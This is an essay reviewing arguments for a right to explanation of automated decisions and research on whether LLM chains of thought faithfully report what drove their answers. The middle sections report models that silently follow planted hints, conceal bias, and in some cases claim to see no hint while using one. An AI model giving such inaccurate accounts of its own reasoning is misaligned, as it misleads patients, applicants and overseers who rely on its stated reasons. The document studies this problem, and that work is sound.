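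Kim and Routledge use a simple scoring model to show what a specific explanation would contain. The model multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. A general explanation lists the largest weights, while a specific one lists the largest products of weight and fact. Suppose income has a weight of 0.5 and length of credit history a weight of 0.3, and the model measures both facts as distances from the average. An applicant with an average income (0) and a very short history (−3) gets 0 for income and −0.9 for history. The general explanation would put income first, but the short history lowered this applicant's score. An LLM has no such list of weights, and they accept that explaining complex networks remains difficult.

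The argument from trust covers services that people could avoid, such as a job-search site, which Vredenburgh's argument may not. Lui, Lamb and Durodola apply it to lending in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*. The argument is little use to a defendant, who never consented to the court's procedures. It also doesn't settle whether only an explanation can assure people. Kim and Routledge first describe readiness to explain as a unique way to assure people, but later call it a fitting sign of commitment, "although perhaps not exhaustive". If independent audits could reassure people equally well, an explanation would be only one option. Kim and Routledge reply to a similar suggestion about compensation that people need information to discover whether a company has wronged them, but an audit could sometimes provide that information.

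### Whether other remedies would work better

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a decision. They examine a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify how they use it in terms all citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They find these rights unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what their supporters want.

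Suppose a welfare office stops someone's payments because it has the wrong income on file. The claimant needs the money more than an explanation. If an official with the power to restore payments checked every stopped claim, the claimant would benefit without having to ask, as would people too ill to read a letter. An audit of 10,000 decisions is also much more likely to detect discrimination than an explanation given to one person. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

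How rarely people need an explanation seems the wrong test of whether they are owed one. Most people never need to appeal against a criminal conviction, and that isn't a reason to abolish appeals. People also can't usually tell that their case is exceptional until somebody explains the decision. Vredenburgh similarly argues that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal. Checks that don't depend on an appeal avoid this problem, but the official doing them still needs an explanation of what the decision relied on. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection therefore works better against a right to receive an explanation personally than against a duty on institutions to be able to produce one.

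### Whether software can supply the right kind of reason

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide explanations that do what their supporters want. Taylor thinks a good explanation must identify the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way, at a level of detail that suits the recipient's purpose.

Suppose a lender rejects a mortgage application and truthfully says it did so because the applicant lacked a long loan history. A long history might count because it shows that someone borrows responsibly, or only because it tends to accompany wealth. The lender's statement is true either way, but the second reason is arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality, so the applicant needs to know why loan history counts to judge the decision.

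Taylor sees three problems with a right to explanation. Developers may be unable to identify what made the difference in a complex system. Software also has no reasons of its own to give. Finally, institutions would face far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever did, so the benefits would need to be very large to justify it. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

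The first problem is partly technical. A lender can rerun an LLM on an application with one fact changed, which identifies some of the factors that mattered, though not why they did. As for the second, the lender has reasons even if the software doesn't. Someone chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which information it would receive, and that person should be able to say why loan history may count. Taylor objects that companies often keep their reasons secret, but a right to an explanation would oblige them to disclose those reasons. A more serious difficulty is that the lender may sincerely defend loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing without knowing that the model uses it as a sign of wealth.

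Vredenburgh responds to the third problem by arguing that many laws already require decision-makers to give reasons, which suggests that the burden is tolerable. Taylor's alternative also leaves a gap, because a refused applicant could not learn what to change from statistics showing that a lender treats groups equally. Taylor partly acknowledges this gap, saying it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve individual autonomy.

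### The charge of a double standard

Few people would expect a bank manager to list the exact weight of every factor in a decision. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand more transparency from machines than they have ever had from humans, whose accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly argue that supporters of a right to explanation have no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

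This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks people are owed explanations only for decisions made by machines, but the right Vredenburgh defends applies to human bureaucracies too. Kim and Routledge also reject a double standard. They think the same standard has different consequences for algorithms because an algorithm's uses are so hard to predict, whereas a surgeon can usually describe an operation fairly completely beforehand. Taylor cites Günther and Kasirzadeh, who by contrast defend a double standard and argue that automated systems should be more transparent than people.

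Vredenburgh suggests that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because explanations of software are easy to produce. This assumption is too optimistic for LLMs because it is hard to find out what produced an output, even though the models can easily generate text that sounds like an explanation.

A better reason for treating LLMs and officials differently is that a tribunal can already question officials under oath, and a manager can discipline them. Different officials also make different mistakes, whereas five banks using the same LLM might all refuse the same person because of one fault in it. So a single standard of accountability for decisions could require more documentation and testing for an LLM than for a loan officer.

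The standard also has the same limits for people and computers. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) points out that a driver filmed going through a red light needs only a simple description of what happened, not a full explanation of the ticket. It would make little difference whether a computer or a police officer had watched the video.

### When the criteria can't be written down in advance

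Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right to explanation. To serve this interest, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable by someone independent. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker must discover the criteria along the way.

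Entry to a clinical trial is close to the opposite case, because the trial's protocol lists the criteria. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that uses logic software to determine from such criteria whether a patient is eligible. It outputs the decision along with its derivation, the assumptions behind it, and the conditions that would reverse the decision. Anyone can inspect these or run the derivation again.

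Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a new business succeed, and an experienced loan officer may respond to things that are hard to put into words, such as how an owner talks about a supplier who let them down. If the bank requires reasons that an outsider can check, the officer can consider only the factors that are easy to state, which makes the decisions worse, or keep using their full judgement and cite checkable factors afterwards, which makes the explanations unreliable. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and an analogous one in AI systems. An LLM that draws on hundreds of faint clues in an application letter would be a plausible example.

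How much damage this does depends on how open-ended the decision is. The argument is strongest for decisions like hiring and funding new businesses. In criminal trials and welfare claims, the law has to state its criteria in advance, because people couldn't otherwise know how to comply. Lending falls in between, since the lender knows it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it. The studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which suggests that the loss is sometimes small.

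Vredenburgh could reply that a general description of the rules is less than the "thick" explanation Cordasco and Véliz have in mind. This reply has limited force, because Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful, and in an open-ended decision a short list of rules may be badly misleading. Cordasco and Véliz think that when institutions do owe people thick explanations, the reason is legality, fairness or trust. A defendant or a victim of discrimination would therefore keep a strong claim to one, while a disappointed entrepreneur might not.

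### What theories of fair procedure require in court

Courts have particular reason to explain their decisions, because litigants need to be able to answer the material a judge relies on. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask what explanation a litigant should receive when AI has assisted the judge. They ask whether it should cover the system in general or the specific output, and whether it must be faithful or can be a plausible approximation. They also ask whether courts should choose a more interpretable system even if it is less accurate.

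ADELE, a pilot project for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but can't show how it reached a particular prediction, so users get a general description. Brazil's INACIA uses an LLM to sort cases by their legal merit and give specific reasons for each classification. These reasons are more useful to a litigant who wants to object, but the LLM generates them itself, and there is no guarantee that they reflect how it classified the case.

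Metikoš and van Domselaar draw on theories of procedural justice, which disagree about why litigants should be able to contest a decision. Utilitarians, especially those in the law and economics tradition, value contestation because it corrects errors. On this view, an explanation should contain whatever exposes errors at the lowest cost. Suppose explanations cost a court €50 per case and lead it to correct one extra wrong judgment in every 200 cases. Each correction then costs €10,000, so the explanations are worthwhile if a wrong judgment does more than €10,000 of harm. A general report of error rates might be better than an individual explanation, and a plausible approximation is acceptable if it exposes as many errors. A court should give up accuracy only if better contestation more than makes up for the loss.

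Rights-based theories don't add all harms and benefits into a single total. Ronald Dworkin's version still concerns outcomes, but it distinguishes the ordinary harm of losing a case from the moral harm of an unjust verdict. In his view, people are entitled to procedures that take this moral harm seriously, even when ignoring it would save money. A defendant facing prison would then have a strong claim to a specific and faithful explanation of an AI risk profile, because the explanation might show that the profile was unjustified. Someone disputing a small fee would have a weaker claim.

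Dignitarian theories, which are also rights-based, hold that the process matters in itself. They require courts to treat litigants as rational agents who can understand and answer the case against them, even if their answer does not change the outcome. A false but convincing explanation would fail this test no matter how few errors it caused, because the litigant would be answering reasons that played no part in the case. Such theories also give a court some reason to accept a less accurate system that it can explain.

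Relational theories regard litigants as social beings who see their standing in the community reflected in how a court treats them. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that this approach could best protect people's ability to contest decisions because it considers whether the right to an explanation works in practice. A faithful 40-page technical report would do little for a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer. The tenant needs a specific explanation in language they can follow, help in using it, and someone who will listen to their reply. This is close to Vredenburgh's free experts. The explanation must still be faithful, or the tenant will contest the wrong reasons.

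### Whether LLMs make the right affordable

LLMs complicate the argument about cost because they write personal explanations for almost nothing. Munch and Bjerring (2024), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, describe a hospital whose opaque software classifies tumours as benign or malignant. SHAP values can show how much a tumour's size and density contributed to the classification, but most patients can't read a chart of them. The hospital needs specialists to interpret the chart for each patient, and Munch and Bjerring regard this labour as the main cost of respecting the right to an explanation.

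They propose training an LLM to do the specialists' work. Medical experts write explanations for a range of cases and possible questions, and the LLM learns to produce similar ones from a patient's data, the SHAP values and the diagnosis. Patients can then ask follow-up questions. A system called TalkToModel already lets users question a machine-learning model in ordinary language. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend using LLM explanations to make faithful technical methods easier to use.

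If this works, it weakens one side of Vredenburgh's dilemma, because tailoring an explanation to each person would no longer cost too much. But the LLM only reduces the cost of wording the explanation. The hospital still has to find out what drove the diagnosis, and someone still has to deal with patients' objections. When an LLM made the decision itself, finding out what drove it is the expensive part.

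Munch and Bjerring conclude that the solution raises serious ethical problems. One is discrimination, because patients have to type what they want to know, and people of higher socioeconomic status are on average better at expressing their needs in words. A doctor can also notice that a patient looks confused, which a text-based LLM can't do. However, Munch and Bjerring acknowledge that doctors have class biases too. For many people, the realistic alternative is a form letter or nothing, and an LLM that can repeat an explanation at any hour may help those who can't afford an adviser. Hospitals could reduce the problem by giving everyone a basic explanation without waiting to be asked.

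LLMs can also reveal confidential information from their training data, and malicious users can write prompts that draw out unauthorised responses. Munch and Bjerring suggest restricting access and using training methods that make individual records hard to recover. This privacy risk looks the most manageable of the three problems. A hospital could train the LLM on invented cases, or use a general-purpose model and give it only the current patient's data.

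Fabrication is the hardest to deal with. Munch and Bjerring imagine an LLM that tells a patient that their disease is mainly genetic when the main cause is their lifestyle, so the patient sees no reason to change it. They propose better training data, checks against medical literature, and human review of high-stakes explanations and random samples. Checking the literature would catch false medical claims, but not a false account of how the software reached its diagnosis. An article can confirm that dense tumours are more often malignant without showing that density influenced this diagnosis. Their example also confuses what caused the disease with what influenced the software's prediction, since SHAP values show only the second. An LLM could easily confuse patients in the same way.

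Random checks have limits as well. Suppose a hospital sends out 10,000 explanations a year and 3% of them are seriously wrong. If staff check a random 5%, they will find about 15 of the 300 bad ones. That is enough to estimate how often the LLM goes wrong, but about 285 patients still have a false explanation. Automatic comparison with the SHAP values could catch many of these, but if an LLM made the decision and is explaining itself, there is no definite source to compare the text with.

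Explanations that take little effort to produce could also help institutions appear to respect the right. A lender could send every refused applicant a polite, personal letter and answer questions indefinitely without anyone at the company examining any of the refusals. An LLM could have written Hansson such a letter within seconds, but she would still have needed someone with authority at the company to admit a mistake and change her limit.

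## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons match what changed its answer

Suppose a lender's LLM refuses an application and gives low income as the reason. Someone with access to the model can raise the income on the form, leave the rest unchanged and run the model again. If the model still refuses, but approves once the postcode changes, the stated reason was probably wrong. In most tests of faithfulness, researchers similarly change something, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentioned what they changed.

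Researchers can change the question to see which facts the answer depends on. They can also change the model's chain of thought, for example by inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all.

### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B, followed by a new question. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models often chose B for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position in their chains of thought and instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

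In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then compared the new answer with the original. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains that if the answer changes, the model wasn't ignoring its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found cases where a model gave the correct answer although a step in its chain was wrong, so something besides the written steps must have contributed.

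In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models prompts that included a hint, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the hinted answer, often in place of the one they would otherwise have given, and justified it as if they had worked it out. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

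These rates depend on the experiment as well as the model. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a specialised reasoning model. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one, which is worse for a reader who believes it than saying nothing about hints.

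### Three commercial models on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the first test, the models gave up to five reasons for each answer and quoted the words in the question that each reason relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to a rare immune disorder. The model cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells, so the researchers asked the question three more times, blacking out a different one of these each time. Across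 all the questions, only about 10% of removals changed the answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered questions (first test) | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Chose B wrongly after examples that all had B as the answer | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Followed a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
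| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing reasons corrected a model's answer in 14–31% of removals where the original answer was wrong, and made it wrong in 5–11% of removals where the original was right. They conclude that removing reasons helped more often than it harmed, and that the reasons were therefore often unfaithful.

I don't think that follows from their numbers.

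The models got few questions wrong (only 8 in ChatGPT's case), so removing the quoted words changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. When a removal corrects a wrong answer, it also shows that the quoted words had influenced the model, which is what a faithful explanation should report. The 10% figure is better evidence.

The second test repeated Turpin and colleagues' trick with three examples whose correct answer was always B. The pattern had almost no effect. When B was wrong, the models chose it in 1–2% of cases, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. No explanation mentioned position, but here the omission was accurate. Newer models may be harder to bias in this way, or the MedQA questions may have been too easy to reveal the bias.

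In the third test, the prompt included a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". Correct hints raised accuracy to 99% or 100%, and the models followed wrong ones 74–85% of the time. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in about half of its explanations, and followed it about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. A keyword search found no mention of the hint in the other models' explanations, though it may have missed subtle ones.

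Following a hint isn't unreasonable, since the prompt presented it as a fact, but it can mislead a reader who sees only the answer. If a referral letter names the wrong diagnosis and an LLM repeats it with a few sentences of textbook reasoning, a consultant could mistake this for an independent second opinion.

For the last test, each model answered 30 questions that people had posted on r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople trusted all three about equally, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

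Laypeople tended to put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). This relationship was almost absent for ChatGPT (0.03) and Claude (0.12). Lay trust also correlated with physicians' ratings of logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), but only weakly for Claude (0.11). Laypeople found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand. These estimates are rough because there were only 30 answers per model and the raters agreed only moderately. The ratings also measure plausibility and medical quality rather than faithfulness, because even the physicians couldn't tell from the text what had produced an answer.

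### Estimating how much each fact moved an answer

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each fact influenced a model's answer, whereas blacking out a phrase shows only whether the answer changed. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. The model preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

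Their method has five steps:

1. A second LLM lists the facts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times.
3. The researchers measure how far each change shifted the distribution of answers. This is the fact's causal effect.
4. They count how often the explanations imply that the fact mattered.
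5. The correlation between the causal effects and these counts is the faithfulness score.

The measure in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distribution stays the same. For each possible answer, it multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds the results. In the nursing example, the first candidate's chances went from 26% to 70% and the second's from 74% to 30%, so the divergence is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. If a fact has several alternative values, the method averages over them. Chance can strongly affect estimates based on fifty answers, so a statistical model pools information across questions, assuming that facts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

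On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

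The overall score can be a poor guide to which model is safer. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o (0.75 against 0.56), but its explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed caution. When asked to choose between a rich man and a poor one, GPT-4o would decline and say that the question was ambiguous, but it often did choose once the researchers removed the information about wealth. A hospital or employer would want to know both a model's score and which facts its explanations leave out.

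### Two larger clinical audits

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (August 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". They checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the new information and whether the answer changed. For the 11 models whose chains they could examine, the chain didn't mention the new information and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic kind, but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute kind.

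A model can reasonably keep its answer when a question is edited. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and thought the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The criticism therefore depends on what the chain left out, and some of those omissions were justified. An explanation needn't mention a patient's sex if it makes no difference to the answer. Under Matton and colleagues' method, leaving out a fact that had no effect would count in the explanation's favour. The mountain sickness example is more damaging, because the model reasoned about a question nobody had asked.

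Two other results from the same audit are more persuasive. Deleting or altering steps in the chain of thought barely changed accuracy, and nine open models typically did no better with a chain than when answering directly. Xu and colleagues call such chains "decorative", meaning they don't drive the answer. They point out that a decorative chain isn't necessarily unfaithful and may still help a doctor check the answer. Most of the models were small, and a model may depend more on written steps when a task is too hard to do without them.

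The September audit, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts it said were behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. That share averaged 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones, and it was also lower when a model gave the same answer consistently.

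*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* suggests that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add clinical reasons afterwards. The audit deleted clinical concepts from cases and checked whether the answers changed. An answer may stay the same because an easy case contains other clues that point the same way, and a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any edit. The audit also tested paraphrases that kept every clinical detail, and these changed the answer about 22% of the time on average. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, deletions changed 23% of answers and paraphrases only 10%, so the concepts seem to have mattered. For MiniMax-M2.5 the figures were 13% and 14%, so the deletions may have shown only that the model is sensitive to wording.

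All these medical tests use multiple-choice questions or short forum posts. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that faithfulness was the least well covered part of clinical reasoning. They say researchers still need to design faithfulness tests for long patient records, where a later entry can overrule an earlier one.

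### When one reason can stand in for another

Deleting one reason at a time understates the importance of reasons that can replace each other. Suppose a model cites a blood test and a scan, either of which would be enough for its diagnosis. Deleting either one leaves the diagnosis unchanged because the other remains, so this method would count both as irrelevant.

This may well have happened in Afolabi and colleagues' study. When they blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in the case of the six-month-old boy, the next sentence still mentioned "his bacterial infections". They accept that removing one reason at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons mattered. The low percentages in these studies therefore don't show that the models invented the remaining reasons.

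Lanham and colleagues' truncation test partly avoids the problem by removing a step and every step after it. *LIFT* (2025) defines the test's result as the log probability of the answer given the full chain, minus its log probability given only the steps before the cut. If the difference is small, the earlier steps had already settled the answer.

Sometimes a model makes up for a deleted step by a route that its written reasoning leaves out. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", perhaps because it had memorised the answer. If so, the explanation can't be defended as merely redundant, because it omitted a route that was enough by itself to produce the answer. Researchers usually have to examine the model's internals to find such a route.

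### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Another remedy is to delete, all at once, the facts an explanation cites. One of the standard measures of faithfulness does this, but its results can differ from those of the others. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three such measures. In the formulas, s(x) is how strongly the model supports its output given input x, and R is the set of facts the explanation cites.

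- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A high value is better, because it means that the output needed the named facts.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A low value is better, because it means that the named facts were nearly enough by themselves.
- Infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is a list of feature attribution scores and I is a change to the input. The first term is the effect that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual effect. A low value is better.

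Shanklin and colleagues use a made-up model with four features to prove that any two of these can conflict. In a lending example, the features could be credit score, income, debt and length of employment, with s as the model's support for refusing a loan.

| Facts the model receives | Support for refusal |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| Income and debt | 7 |
| Debt and employment | 6 |
| Credit score and employment | 5 |
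| Credit score and income | 1 |

One explanation names income and debt, and another names debt and employment. The first has the better (lower) sufficiency, at 20 − 7 = 13 against 20 − 6 = 14, but the second has the better (higher) comprehensiveness. Deleting debt and employment leaves the credit score and income, which gives 20 − 1 = 19, while deleting income and debt leaves the credit score and employment, which gives 20 − 5 = 15.

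A different explanation scores best on infidelity. In the same example, deleting the facts one at a time lowers the support by 12 for the credit score, 3 for income, 2 for debt and 1 for employment. An explanation that assigns the facts exactly those scores has an infidelity of zero, the best possible score. But its top two facts, credit score and income, come last on both other measures, with a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14. The credit score matters a lot when combined with the other facts but very little without them.

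Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so no calculation can settle which measure is right. Sufficiency is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a few facts are enough to trigger refusals. An applicant wants to know whether the refusal depended on the facts in the letter, and comprehensiveness comes closer to testing that. Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a faithfulness score should justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose and setting, and they apply this to the notices US lenders send.

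### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread across many parts that work at once, so a short text has to leave most of it out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention it. They then examined those chains in other ways.

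One test replaced each model's chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer depended on it. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The models also wrote many chains for the same question, which contained a hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in formatting, extra chains made little difference.

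Finally, they separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but supplied the chain the model had written after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model on every task, so the chains carried some of the hint's influence even though they didn't mention the professor.

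This is good evidence that chains of thought can influence answers, but it doesn't help the reader much. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for C, and the argument leads it to answer C, the argument helped cause the answer, but the reader doesn't learn about the professor's influence. A doctor or loan officer also usually sees one explanation, not 16. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give an 89% chance of at least one mention, but 87% of readers who saw a single chain would see no mention of it.

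Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the LLM they used to detect mentions of hints was unreliable, although their results held when they kept only chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words. They seem right to be cautious about terminology, because an unmentioned hint shows that an explanation left out something decisive, but some of what it included may still be true. Still, the omission may be all that matters to someone trying to find out why a model refused a loan.

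### Whether newer models explain themselves better

The models in all these studies were released before July 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the latest ones. The trend in faithfulness among the older models is unclear. Reasoning training seems to have made DeepSeek's models more likely to mention the hints they used, and the position trick that changed GPT-3.5's answers had almost no effect on ChatGPT-5. But Matton and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 higher faithfulness scores than GPT-4o, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence from Lanham and colleagues that larger models gave less faithful explanations. A hospital can't assume that a model that diagnoses more accurately also gives more faithful reasons for its diagnoses.

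### What a faithful chain of thought would need

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, not on a hidden motive. The chain must be complete, which means it discloses every critical cause, though it needn't describe every internal computation. It must also be sound by appropriate standards, such as logic or the law.

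Two examples show how a model's written steps can differ from what produced its answer. Both involve finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. In the first example, the prompt contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. In the second, the model works out the third side as 16 cm but later uses 13 cm without comment, so it gets the right perimeter even though its written steps would lead to a wrong one.

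Soundness fits poorly with the other three requirements, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by saying soundness isn't strictly required, but they also call all four requirements jointly necessary.

No single test covers every requirement. Removing a cited fact or a step mainly tests causal relevance, while planting a hint tests completeness and causal dependence. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model that rarely mentions hints explains its answers unfaithfully, but one that always mentions them may still include steps that did not affect its answer.

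They also examined how often researchers assume that chains of thought are faithful. They used GPT-4o to search 1,000 papers on the technique, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, for those whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the chains were unfaithful. These made up 21.7% of the total. The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers), 38% for autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37), and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13). The law and finance sample is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the medical share is worrying given how the models did on medical questions.

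Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, and don't want researchers to abandon them. They ask anyone who presents a chain as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result. A hospital could ask the same of a company selling it a diagnostic LLM and insist on tests that use real patient records instead of exam questions.

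## What developers learn by examining a model's internal computation

Tests that don't look inside a model can show that an explanation left out something that changed the answer, but they reveal much less about how the model reached that answer. Barez and colleagues list hidden shortcuts, such as a memorised answer, as a fault that researchers can detect only with access to the model's internals. The company that trained the model has that access, so it can record the activity of every neuron while the model runs and change that activity to see what happens.

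### Features, graphs and interventions

A single neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by training a second network to imitate the model's neurons using a much larger number of units, called features. Training penalises both errors and having many features active at once. A feature that is rarely active often represents something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest of these networks had 30 million features, and on average about 235 were active on each token.

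Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and the labels can be wrong. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because Ameisen and colleagues could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on passages alone.

An attribution graph shows how the active features led to one token of one answer. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

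A = a × w,

where a is how active s is and w is the weight of the connection between them. If the "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to "Texas". The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Some come from "error nodes", which stand for whatever the imitation failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those. Researchers then remove the weakest parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.

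In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

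The graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. To check a link, researchers change the features' activity in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku, the Claude model mentioned earlier, added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, but its explanation described carrying the 1. In the graph, the path for rough size runs from features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the path for the last digit, a feature that works like an entry in an addition table responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths lead to the answer, 95.

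The interventions mostly support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path broke down, the rough estimate remained, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The final 8 is what you would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the account isn't complete.

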